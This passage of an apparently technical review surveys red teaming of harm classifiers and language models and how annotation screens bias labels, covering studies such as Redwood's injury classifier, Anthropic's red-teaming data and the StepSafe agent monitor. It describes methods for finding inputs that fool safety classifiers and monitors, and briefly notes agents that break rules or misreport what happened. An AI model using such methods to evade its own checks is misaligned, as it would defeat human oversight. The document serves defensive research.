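The original classifier scores zero on the adversarial test set because the set contains only offensive messages that it had passed. Training on adversarial messages helped the classifier catch new ones, but it also led to more false alarms on Wikipedia comments, where recall rose from 82% to 86% while precision fell from 85% to 71%.

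The collection method may explain part of this. Workers looked only for false negatives, and the harmless examples came from an unrelated collection of friendly small talk, with nine for every offensive message. Nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive, so the new data did little to train the classifier to pass them.

### Hunting for false positives as well

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators try to fool a hate speech classifier by writing hateful entries that it might pass and harmless entries that it might flag. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The first classifier was trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 public datasets, and the team trained a new one after each round.

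The instructions changed each round. In round 1, annotators used their own ideas and the classifier's live verdicts. In round 2, they worked from a list of 22 known weak points that the team had drawn from earlier research. In round 3, they found real hateful posts online and reworked them. In round 4, each annotator studied both hate and ordinary discussion about one assigned group. Half the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were edited versions of other entries, changed so that they had the opposite label. Annotators wrote these edited versions without seeing the classifier's verdict.

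| Round | Entries | Misclassified overall | Harmless entries flagged | Hateful entries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

(The paper's prose swaps the last two columns, but only the order given here fits the overall figure for round 1.)

The overall error rate halved, though it stopped falling after round 3, and the classifier missed a slightly higher share of hate in round 4 than in round 2. These rates are hard to interpret because the annotators were improving too. Running every classifier on the same texts gives a fairer comparison. On the test set from round 4, the four successive classifiers had macro F1 scores of 0.61, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.76.

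The round 1 data did not improve performance on round 4, even though it raised the score on round 1's own test set from 0.45 to 0.90. The classifier had apparently learned to handle the kinds of entries people invent without guidance. The big gain came from the round 2 data, when annotators first had the list of weak points and first made edits. Vidgen and colleagues introduced both changes at once and also gave the round 2 data extra weight in training, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

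Accuracy on HateCheck, the suite of short test cases, rose from 60% to 95% between the first classifier and the fourth. This increase probably overstates how well the method works, because the list of weak points largely matched what HateCheck tests.

The project also had problems that are likely whenever annotators are scored on their attacks. Some annotators resubmitted the same sentence with a different group each time, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The team banned these repeats because they add little once a classifier learns the pattern, which it does quickly. Other annotators wrote unrealistic sentences to fit the weak point they had to target.

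The data also reflected annotators' personal habits. Classifiers performed substantially worse on entries from annotators whose work was not in the training set. The team then made sure that about half of each test set came from such annotators.

An entry may appear to fool a classifier only because its label is wrong, so in rounds 2 to 4, three to five other annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, one checked each edit, and an expert reviewed the disputed ones. Agreement among the checkers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Entries based on real posts contained more veiled hostility, which people also find harder to label. A drawback of the method is that the texts most likely to fool a good classifier often have the least certain labels.

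### A tool that helps people attack

As a classifier improves, people take longer to find each new mistake, which makes the data more expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this time and built a tool to reduce it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. People could apply this rule without special training.

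The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts of fan fiction with machine-written continuations. Contractors then attacked it through a web page that showed the classifier's score for whatever they typed. They could submit a text if it scored below 0.05 and they judged it injurious. This produced 1,492 training examples. Partway through, the researchers swapped in a classifier trained on the early submissions, so that contractors would have to find different weaknesses.

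In a later round, the researchers gave the contractors a text that described an injury and asked them to rewrite it to lower the classifier's score while keeping the injury. The page highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible substitutes, sorted by how much they would lower the score. The contractor still had to decide whether the rewritten text described an injury. This round added 4,904 training examples.

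The researchers then retrained the classifier on all the adversarial examples, which is called adversarial training. They removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

To test the result, contractors attacked four classifiers: the baseline and three versions trained with successively more adversarial data. Each contractor got a random classifier each day and didn't know which one it was. Working on the same classifier all day let them learn its weaknesses, and the rotation spread the best attackers across all four. Two other contractors labelled each successful text, and a third settled disagreements. A smaller experiment measured how long a successful attack took with and without the tool. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

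| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

At these rates, eight hours of attacking the baseline would yield 24 successes without the tool and 37 with it. Eight hours against the retrained classifier would yield 11 and 18. The tool cut the time per success by more than a third in both cases, but attacking the retrained classifier with the tool was still slower than attacking the baseline without it.

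These times depend on a very strict threshold. For the final tests, the researchers lowered it from 0.05 to about 0.002, but rescaled the score so that the contractors still saw a target of 0.05. At the stricter threshold, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly matters for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a chatbot's detector that blocked a quarter of harmless replies would be close to useless. A more permissive detector would presumably be easier to fool.

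Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a new collection of 100,033. The baseline already missed so few that this test could hardly have shown an improvement.

The successful attacks also became milder. A researcher rated ten texts per classifier for severity without knowing which classifier each text had fooled. In the worst text that fooled the baseline, a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the fully retrained classifier only implied that a character's father had died. However, when the researchers used the same tool to attack the classifiers themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the contractors' results reflect how they attacked as well as how robust the classifiers were.

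Adversarial texts were also harder to label. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial texts in the final test and on 0.39% of ordinary ones. In the training data, labellers marked only 46% of the examples written without the tool as injurious, and 62% of those written with it. An attacker's opinion that a text is harmful is therefore only a proposed label. If labellers reject it, the text can still go into the training set as a harmless example.

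### Provoking the language model

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on language models from 324 crowd workers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They told workers to "make the AI behave badly" in an open conversation, and asked them to be creative and avoid obvious profanity. Workers chose the topic, with a few suggestions to start from, and wrote a short description of their plan beforehand.

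The conversations were meant to last about four turns. After each message from the worker, the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Each choice became a training example, and the second reply gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately didn't define "harmful", which they considered too complex and subjective, and let the workers decide what counted.

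Behind the same screen were 12 different systems, made up of four types of assistant in three sizes:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a system that generated 16 replies and showed the two that scored as least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to give replies with good scores.

The researchers assigned workers to systems at random and didn't tell them which one they had. This kept skilled attackers from choosing the weakest target and let the team compare success rates between systems. Nearly half the attacks went to the largest prompted model because workers' choices there trained the preference model, which supplied the scores for the last two types. The preference model learns from pairs of replies, as NAVER Cloud's reward model does.

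Workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful. To check whether other people agreed, the researchers had three reviewers rate the attack's success in each of 1,000 transcripts. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
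| Attacker and three reviewers | Success or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. Reducing the scale to two options improved agreement, because ratings of 3 and 4 then count as the same answer. Leaving out the attacker's rating improved it slightly further. Attackers know what they were trying to achieve and may also be inclined to count a near miss as a success.

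The data was also uneven because about 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a fill-in-the-blank sentence to ask for insults, much as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had reused theirs. None of the attacks asked for malicious code, although the models had learned to program. The researchers also couldn't tell whether workers knew enough chemistry to judge whether an alarming answer about drugs was dangerous. Open-ended red teaming collects only the attacks that its participants think of trying, so experts may have to supply the rest.

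### Worse is not the same as harmful

A choice between two replies doesn't show whether either one is harmful. For example, a user might ask two assistants how to get back at a noisy neighbour, get two replies from each, and choose one from each pair without judging whether any of them is harmful.

| Assistant | Reply A | Reply B | Worker's choice | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ask her to turn it down." | "Play your own music louder." | B is worse | Neither |
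| 2 | "Scratch her car." | "Poison her dog." | B is worse | Both |

The worker's choice is the same in both rows. A developer who labelled every chosen reply "harmful" and every other reply "harmless" would teach the detector that recommending scratching a car is harmless. Labels made this way would often be wrong in Ganguli and colleagues' data. Most attacks failed, and one type of system showed only the two mildest of 16 replies, so the "more harmful" reply in many of those pairs was probably harmless.

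The training formula has the same limitation. A preference model learns only from the difference between the two replies' scores, r(better) and r(worse). If every reply in a conversation gained the same constant c, that difference would not change:

(r(better) + c) − (r(worse) + c) = r(better) − r(worse)

Comparisons rank the replies but don't establish where on the scale harm begins. The scores in each conversation could be shifted by a different constant without changing the rankings, so a harmless reply in one conversation might score as badly as a harmful reply in another. A developer therefore needs some absolute labels to set a detector's threshold.

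The workers rate their own success on an absolute scale, but each rating covers a whole conversation and doesn't identify which reply was harmful. An interface could collect a label for each reply by asking which replies are harmful, with the options "neither", "only A", "only B" and "both". "Only A" and "only B" also show which reply is worse, so the interface would need a follow-up question only for "both" and "neither".

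Comparisons still have an advantage when people disagree about what counts as harmful. One person may consider playing loud music harmful and another may not, but both may think it is worse than asking the neighbour to turn hers down.

### What models now do in place of people

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that this limits the number and variety of test cases. Automated attacks cost less. They also spare people from reading distressing material, an argument for automation that Suh (2025) discusses in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. But Suh thinks automation should make human red-teamers more skilled instead of replacing them, and warns that relying on it too much can reduce their control over the work. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) also treats human input as indispensable,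 because automated attacks have limited creativity and coverage.

These arguments rest mostly on experience and principle. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the success and diversity of manual and automated attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that automated and human red teams receive. Finding out whether human or automated red teams produce better training data would require training the same classifier on data from each, at equal cost, and testing both versions on new attacks.

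Redwood's study gives a partial comparison from an earlier generation of models. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase the texts that contractors had written, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier passed. This gave them 12,514 training examples, about eight times as many as the contractors had written unaided. Human labellers marked 21% of the paraphrases as injurious, compared with 46% of the contractors' texts. The paraphrases still yielded more injurious examples, about 2,600 against the contractors' 700, but people also had to read about 9,900 paraphrases that were not marked injurious.

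The researchers also tried to train a language model to generate its own attacks, but gave up. Its texts became repetitive, and many exposed false positives when the researchers wanted false negatives. They also identified a more basic difficulty, which is that the attacking model must label a text correctly to detect a classifier's mistake, and a model that could do this reliably could replace the classifier.

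Newer systems can partly avoid this difficulty. A large model may be able to label texts correctly but be too slow or expensive to check every one. It can still produce training data for a small detector. A developer can also choose the label first and have a model write a text to match.

Anthropic used automated attacks in this supporting role for an earlier version of its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a language model that outlines a long conversation and then fills it in. When the team trained classifiers on all the successful attacks that met its initial criteria, the classifiers refused too many harmless prompts. The team therefore filtered the attacks and added a nearly equal number of generated harmless questions about the same sort of dangerous topic. Together, the attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than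 2% of the training examples.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from its detector's mistakes. The detector monitors an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. It checks each action before the agent carries it out and decides whether to allow it, ask a question or stop it. The researchers ran the detector on its training data and collected the violations it missed and the safe actions it stopped. They grouped these errors by the kind of rule involved and by what had pushed the agent towards breaking it, such as a user's request or a message from another agent.

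OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then did three jobs that people did in the earlier projects:

1. As the author, it wrote a plan for a new case aimed at one of these groups, including the rules the agent must follow and the violation that should occur.
2. As the generator, it turned the plan into a step-by-step record, together with a harmless twin. The twin was identical up to the decisive action and then differed in one detail, such as the recipient.
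3. As the reviewer, it rejected pairs in which the events made no sense or the labels didn't fit.

For instance, an agent might send a salary file to an outside contractor in one version and to the payroll manager in the other. The twins work much like edit pairs, because a monitor can't tell them apart by topic or earlier events. The process produced 512 pairs, of which 328 were based on the monitor's errors and 184 covered kinds of violation that were rare in the training data. The share of cases in which an agent misreported what had happened grew almost eightfold, but environmental harm remained nearly absent.

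Dinan and colleagues' workers had to fool the classifier to score a point, whereas Gu and colleagues' reviewer doesn't have to show that a new case fools the monitor. The case resembles something the monitor got wrong before, but the monitor may already handle it correctly. New cases are therefore easier to produce, but it is less certain that each one exposes a new weakness.

Gu and colleagues report that adding the pairs improved every measure they used, with fewer missed violations and fewer safe runs interrupted. But the pairs also made the training set larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of targeting the monitor's errors from the benefit of having more data. It also includes no cases written by people.

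Using one model for all three jobs is also risky. If GPT-5.6 wrongly classifies an action as allowed, it can write that action into a harmless twin and then approve the label as reviewer. In the earlier projects, a second person had a chance to object to the label. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the best-scoring version, as a monitor, it failed to stop 18% of unsafe runs in time and interrupted 17.5% of safe ones. Reviewing a case is probably easier than monitoring an agent, because the violation is already marked.

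## How does what annotators see on the screen change their labels?

On IBM's platform, a user who runs a detector sees its labels before deciding whether any of them are wrong. Checking an answer is usually easier than working one out, but seeing the detector's answer first may pull the user's own answer toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974.

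### How anchoring hides a detector's errors

When annotators see only a text, they have to choose between "harmful" and "harmless". If the screen also shows the classifier's verdict, they can first ask whether it is acceptable and consider the other label only if it isn't. Either label may seem acceptable for a borderline text, so annotators tend to keep the one displayed. Accepting it also takes less effort than tagging an error.

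Suppose a detector labels 100 texts, and unaided annotators would find it wrong on 30 of them. The screen then displays its verdicts, and the annotators copy them on a random 40% of the texts and judge the rest as before. On average, 12 of the 30 errors fall among the copied texts, so the annotators tag only 18. The detector's apparent accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, although the detector hasn't changed. If e is the error rate that unaided annotators would find and c is the share of verdicts copied, then

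apparent accuracy = 1 − e(1 − c)

The resulting labels also understate the accuracy of a better detector. A detector that matched the unaided annotators on all 100 texts would score only 88%, because 12 of the labels now repeat the old detector's mistakes. Its lead over the old detector would shrink from 30 points to 6. Retraining the old detector on these labels would also teach it to keep making those 12 mistakes.

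Annotators probably copy the detector's verdict more often when a text is hard to judge, and detectors probably make more mistakes on such texts too. If annotators copied the verdicts on the 40 hardest texts, and 24 of the 30 errors were among them, they would tag only 6 errors and the detector would appear to be 94% accurate.

Red-teamers who attack a detector may be biased towards disagreeing with its verdict, because they succeed only if it is wrong. Redwood's labellers, for instance, rejected many of the contractors' attacks. Anchoring on the detector's verdict is more of a worry when people review verdicts and gain nothing by proving them wrong.

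### Suggested labels for conversation themes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measures how much a language model's suggestions change people's labels. The experiment involved 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations, but the annotators coded themes in recorded conversations rather than judging harm. The main part used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels for themes such as the influence of family and friends. Five crowd workers labelled each excerpt, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

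A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4, each in a different format:

- a line of text after the excerpt that began "Suggested tags";
- the same line, but beginning "Suggested tags from AI";
- coloured highlights on the suggested options in the answer form.

The researchers calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose. The control group's figures show how often people agreed with GPT-4 without seeing its answers.

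| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions, range across formats |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest with the highlights, at 38%. Schroeder and colleagues give no separate figure for the group that knew the suggestions came from AI. But at the usual threshold of three annotators, the three formats were within six points of each other, so disclosure can't have made much difference. Annotators also rated the suggestions about equally helpful in every format. Telling red-teamers on screen that a verdict comes from a detector may therefore do little to prevent anchoring.

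The suggestions did not save time either. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 with the plain line of text, 79 with the line that mentioned AI, and 66 with the highlights. Only the assisted groups had to answer an additional question about how good the suggestions were, which may account for some of the extra time. When the plain line of text showed suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, annotators took an average of 91 seconds. In a replication with conversations from Boston, GPT-4's suggestions raised the average from 72 seconds to 84.

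The researchers then scored the models as a developer might, treating the annotators' majority labels as correct. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. For Llama, the equivalent figures were 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from differences in the annotators' labels. The next table shows GPT-4's F1 on three of the labels, including the one with the largest rise (0.56).

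| Label | Scored against unaided annotators | Scored against annotators who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's suggestions also changed conclusions about the conversations. Annotators who saw them found 19 excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, while unaided annotators found 4.

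Some of these changes may have been improvements. The labelling scheme was complicated, unaided annotators often disagreed, and the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. Assisted annotators felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators. Even so, an F1 of 0.79 is not a fair measure of GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 had influenced the labels it was scored against.

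### Corrections to a parser's output

An older experiment, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used independent judges to test whether anchored labels are worse. It studied how people correct the output of parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. For each word, annotators gave its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. The five annotators were students with two months of training and long practice at the task.

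The researchers used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG, without knowing whether a person or a program had produced it. The researchers scored the parsers against each of the three resulting sets of labels. A parser's score is the percentage of words for which it identified both the right connection and the right relation.

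| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis, reviewed by another person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored about equally against the human analysis, but each scored several points higher than the other against its own corrected output. A team that had built its test set by correcting Turbo's output would have wrongly concluded that Turbo was the better parser. Each parser also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human analysis, which suggests that reviewers had let through answers the two parsers shared.

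The fifth student then ranked the competing answers wherever the reference labels differed, without knowing where the answers came from. When deciding which word another word depends on, these judges preferred the human-based answer over the Turbo-based one 64% of the time, and over the RBG-based one 61% of the time. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the human-based answer 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the part of the task. When both parsers had given the same answer, the range was only 52% to 58%.

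Berzak and colleagues tried to stop reviewers from approving answers passively. Every line ended with a # sign, which the reviewer had to delete to accept the line unchanged. Anchoring appeared anyway, though they didn't test whether it would have been worse without the sign. An "approve" button on a red-teaming screen could fail in the same way, since a reviewer can click it without thinking about the verdict.

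### When suggestions improve labels

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging effect from suggestions. In the experiment, 21 students decided whether German tweets supported, opposed or only mentioned government measures against Covid-19, or were unrelated to them. One group saw no suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a BERT model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. A third started with suggestions from the same model, which the researchers kept retraining on each student's own answers. The table shows the results on 60 tweets with known expert labels.

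| Group | Suggestions that matched the experts | Students' accuracy | Agreement between students (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 97% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Retrained model | 94% | 83% | 0.65 |

However, the 60 test tweets came from the expert-labelled set that the researchers had used to build the model. On tweets held out from training, the model was only 68% accurate. A student who accepted every suggestion from the fixed model would have scored 97% on the test, so the test rewarded copying.

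Beck and colleagues argue that the students remained critical. Those with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not come to trust it more over time. But the rate would have been just as stable if the suggestions had influenced them equally from the start. The researchers excluded one student in the third group who accepted nearly every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet. An interface that records the time spent on each label could catch such cases.

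Whether copying helps depends on who is more often right. Let h be the annotator's accuracy when working alone, d the detector's accuracy, and c the share of verdicts that the annotator copies at random. Then

accuracy of the labels = (1 − c)h + cd

Suppose an annotator is right 85% of the time when judging alone, but copies the detector's verdict on 40% of texts. If the detector is 95% accurate on ordinary text, copying raises the accuracy of the labels to 89%. If it is only 30% accurate on a set of adversarial texts, copying lowers label accuracy to 63%. Red teaming deliberately collects texts that fool the detector, so showing annotators its verdicts can make their labels less accurate there, even if it helps with routine labelling.

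### Equal agreement with and without hints

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, tested hints on a task much closer to guardrail work. They were building a collection of posts that combine text with an image, where each part may look innocent while the combination is hateful, or the reverse. Ten graduate students with backgrounds in psychology or sociology labelled the posts, with three assigned to each. Before judging the combination, the students saw on screen the labels and explanations that two models had produced for the text alone and the image alone.

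To check whether the hints anchored annotators to the models' outputs, the researchers had the same annotators label 500 new posts without hints. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the hints had little anchoring effect.

Kappa measures whether annotators agree with each other, so it can't show whether hints have moved them towards the model. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts without hints. Both call 40 harmful and another 40 harmless, and they disagree on 20. If each calls half of the texts harmful, kappa is 0.60. Now suppose that hints lead both of them to switch the same 10 texts from harmful to harmless and the same 10 others from harmless to harmful. They still agree on 40 harmful and 40 harmless texts, so kappa is still 0.60, even though a fifth of the texts have new labels.

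A direct test would have two groups label the same posts, one with hints and one without, and count how often each group's labels match the model's. Sun and colleagues used different posts for the two conditions, so they couldn't make that comparison. Their annotators had also worked with hints before working without them, so they may have learned how the models labeled posts and kept labeling that way. This would make the two conditions look more alike.

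The researchers also report that kappa reached 0.94 in both conditions after they filtered the data. But the filtering removed posts without a majority label, so agreement was bound to rise. It also removed posts where the majority disagreed with the intended label, which for many posts was the label a model had generated the text to fit. The filtering therefore discarded cases where people rejected a model's label, and a collection of detector errors consists of such cases.

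The hints in this experiment were also weaker than a detector's verdict. They covered the text and the image separately, and annotators still had to work out what the two meant together. On IBM's platform, the detector labels the sentence the user is judging, which gives the user a complete answer to copy.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Interfaces often require more input to reject an answer than to accept it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on 2,784 people who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the mistakes. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

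People who had to enter the right figure flagged fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was similar (68%, compared with 66% for the other half), and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The trade-off still matters to a team that collects detector errors, because the team loses an example each time someone misses a mistake.

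Several red-teaming tools also require less work for some answers than for others. NAVER Cloud's annotators don't have to write a new reply if they give a perfect score, and annotators using Label Studio's template avoid a follow-up question if they mark a reply "Compliant". Nobody has shown that annotators of either tool take these shortcuts, but a team could remove the incentive by requiring the same amount of work after every answer. IBM's separate error tag has the advantage of letting annotators object with less work than a full edit.

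Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. If harm labels follow the same pattern, annotators will correct a detector that wrongly flags a recipe but will often miss mistakes that depend on the details of a policy.

Whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect had no clear effect on how people judged the other seven. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants also made little difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more of its supposed mistakes, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment compares ways of presenting suggestions and can't show how participants would have done without any.

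### Layout and question order

A screen can affect labels even when it shows no suggestions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All the workers read the same definitions, but each was randomly assigned to one of five layouts. Each tweet received labels from three workers in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
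|---|---|---|
| Both options on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers applied a quarter more hate speech labels to the same tweets in the fourth layout than in the first. The single screen had the lowest rates for both kinds of label, possibly because some workers ticked one box and moved on when both applied. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have made workers focus too much on the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design, since it needs the fewest clicks.

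The order in which workers judged the categories also affected their labels. In three of the four comparisons between layouts that differed only in order, workers applied a category's label more often when they judged that category first. Tiredness may explain part of this, especially when workers had to go through up to 50 tweets a second time. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

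The layouts also produced different labels for individual tweets. The researchers compared each tweet's majority label between pairs of layouts, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement comes from having different people in each group, and the researchers don't report how well two groups with the same layout would have agreed.

The effect on trained classifiers was smaller. The researchers trained BERT on the labels from each layout and tested each classifier on labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels. For offensive language, it was 77.2% with labels from the single screen and between 79.2% and 80.2% with the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on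 labels from the others.

Layout could still distort comparisons between rounds of red teaming. If a redesigned screen led annotators to label more texts as harmful, the detector would appear to miss more harm even if neither the detector nor the texts had changed. A database of corrections should therefore record which version of the screen each annotator used. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several layouts, so that the quirks of one screen don't affect the whole collection.

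Some information on a screen changes labels for good reason. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, which made them significantly less likely to label the tweet offensive. The researchers had found that hate speech datasets tended to link features of African American English with toxicity, and that classifiers trained on the data learned the same bias. Knowing the dialect can help a reader understand what a speaker meant, whereas a detector's verdict only offers a guess about the label.

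## What should the interface hide from annotators?

Hiding information from annotators can keep it from influencing their labels. IBM's platform hides the feedback target, which is the language model or detector that a correction concerns. Achintalwar and colleagues describe this in one sentence: "Feedback targets are obfuscated on the user interface (UI) to minimize biases." They don't say which parts of the screen they concealed, how, which biases they had in mind, or whether it worked.

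It is hard to guess what the interface hides, because users pick both the language model and the detector from a sidebar. The sidebar may list them under neutral names such as "Model A", so that users can't favor a company they like. Or the feedback form may not show whether a correction will count against the model or the detector, so that users concentrate on the text. In either case, the database could still record which model or detector each correction applies to.

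Both versions would still show users the detector's scores and labels whenever they run it. Hiding the detector's name does not prevent anchoring, because a user who sees a score of 0.94 still has an answer to copy. A screen could instead name the stigma detector but hide its score. Annotators would then know which detector they were testing but would have to judge the text themselves.

### What an interface can hide

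Researchers call it blinding when they withhold information to protect people's judgements. A red-teaming interface could withhold at least five kinds.

| Information to hide | Bias this addresses | What hiding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's verdict or score | Anchoring on the detector's answer | Annotators lose a hint that is often right, and can't explain why a verdict is wrong |
| The name of the model or detector | Judging a text by the reputation of the system behind it | Annotators can't use what they know about a system's weaknesses |
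| The fact that a case is in dispute | Assuming that the existing label must be wrong | The team has to mix in undisputed cases and pay for more labels |
| Other people's labels | Going along with colleagues | Annotators can't point out each other's misreadings until later |
| The purpose of the task | Giving the answers that the researchers seem to want | Annotators may overlook what matters, and know less about the work they are agreeing to do |

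*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) isolated the effect of a system's name by having language models compare two summaries from the same model, one labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML" (traditional machine learning). Showing the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the probability, depending on the judge, to the answer the labels favoured. The judges were not people, so this is only indirect evidence about annotators. However, Beck and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI affected how they treated its suggestions.

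Reviewers who know that a case is in dispute may look for a mistake in the first label. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026), reviewers relabelled 84 responses on which an automated evaluator and a person had disagreed. They did not see either verdict, and their relabelling changed 18 of the original labels.

Relabelling only the disputed cases can make the detector look more accurate than it is, even when reviewers are blinded. When there are just two possible labels, every change turns a disagreement with the detector into an agreement, so its measured error rate can only fall. Suppose a detector disagrees with the original labels on 100 of 1,000 texts. If blind reviewers change 20 of those labels, its measured error rate falls from 10% to 8%. But if the detector and the first annotator made the same mistake on another 18 texts, nobody will check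 them, and the true error rate is 9.8%. Reviewers should therefore also relabel a random sample of undisputed texts. Mixing these with the disputed texts also hides which ones are disputed.

An annotator who sees that two colleagues chose "harmless" may do the same, and the team then loses an independent opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied a related question in three randomised experiments where participants made decisions with an AI recommendation and some also saw a second opinion. Always showing the second opinion, whether from a person or another AI model, made participants less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI but more likely to reject good advice. When participants could choose whether to ask another person, they sometimes followed less wrong advice without rejecting more good advice. A labelling team could get a similar benefit by hiding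 colleagues' labels until everyone has answered and then letting annotators discuss the differences.

Hiding how a task is put together can also help. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), annotators judged whether a person or an AI wrote each article. The articles formed pairs, one of each kind, but the researchers shuffled the order and didn't mention the pairing. Edit pairs need the same precaution. An annotator who reads a harmful reply and then its edited version can guess that the edit was meant to remove the harm, and may label the edited version harmless without checking.

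Teams can't hide the whole purpose of a task that involves harmful text, because annotators need to know beforehand that they may have to read abuse or descriptions of violence. A team can warn them without mentioning which classifier it is testing or what kind of mistake it expects to find.

### What annotators lose without the verdict

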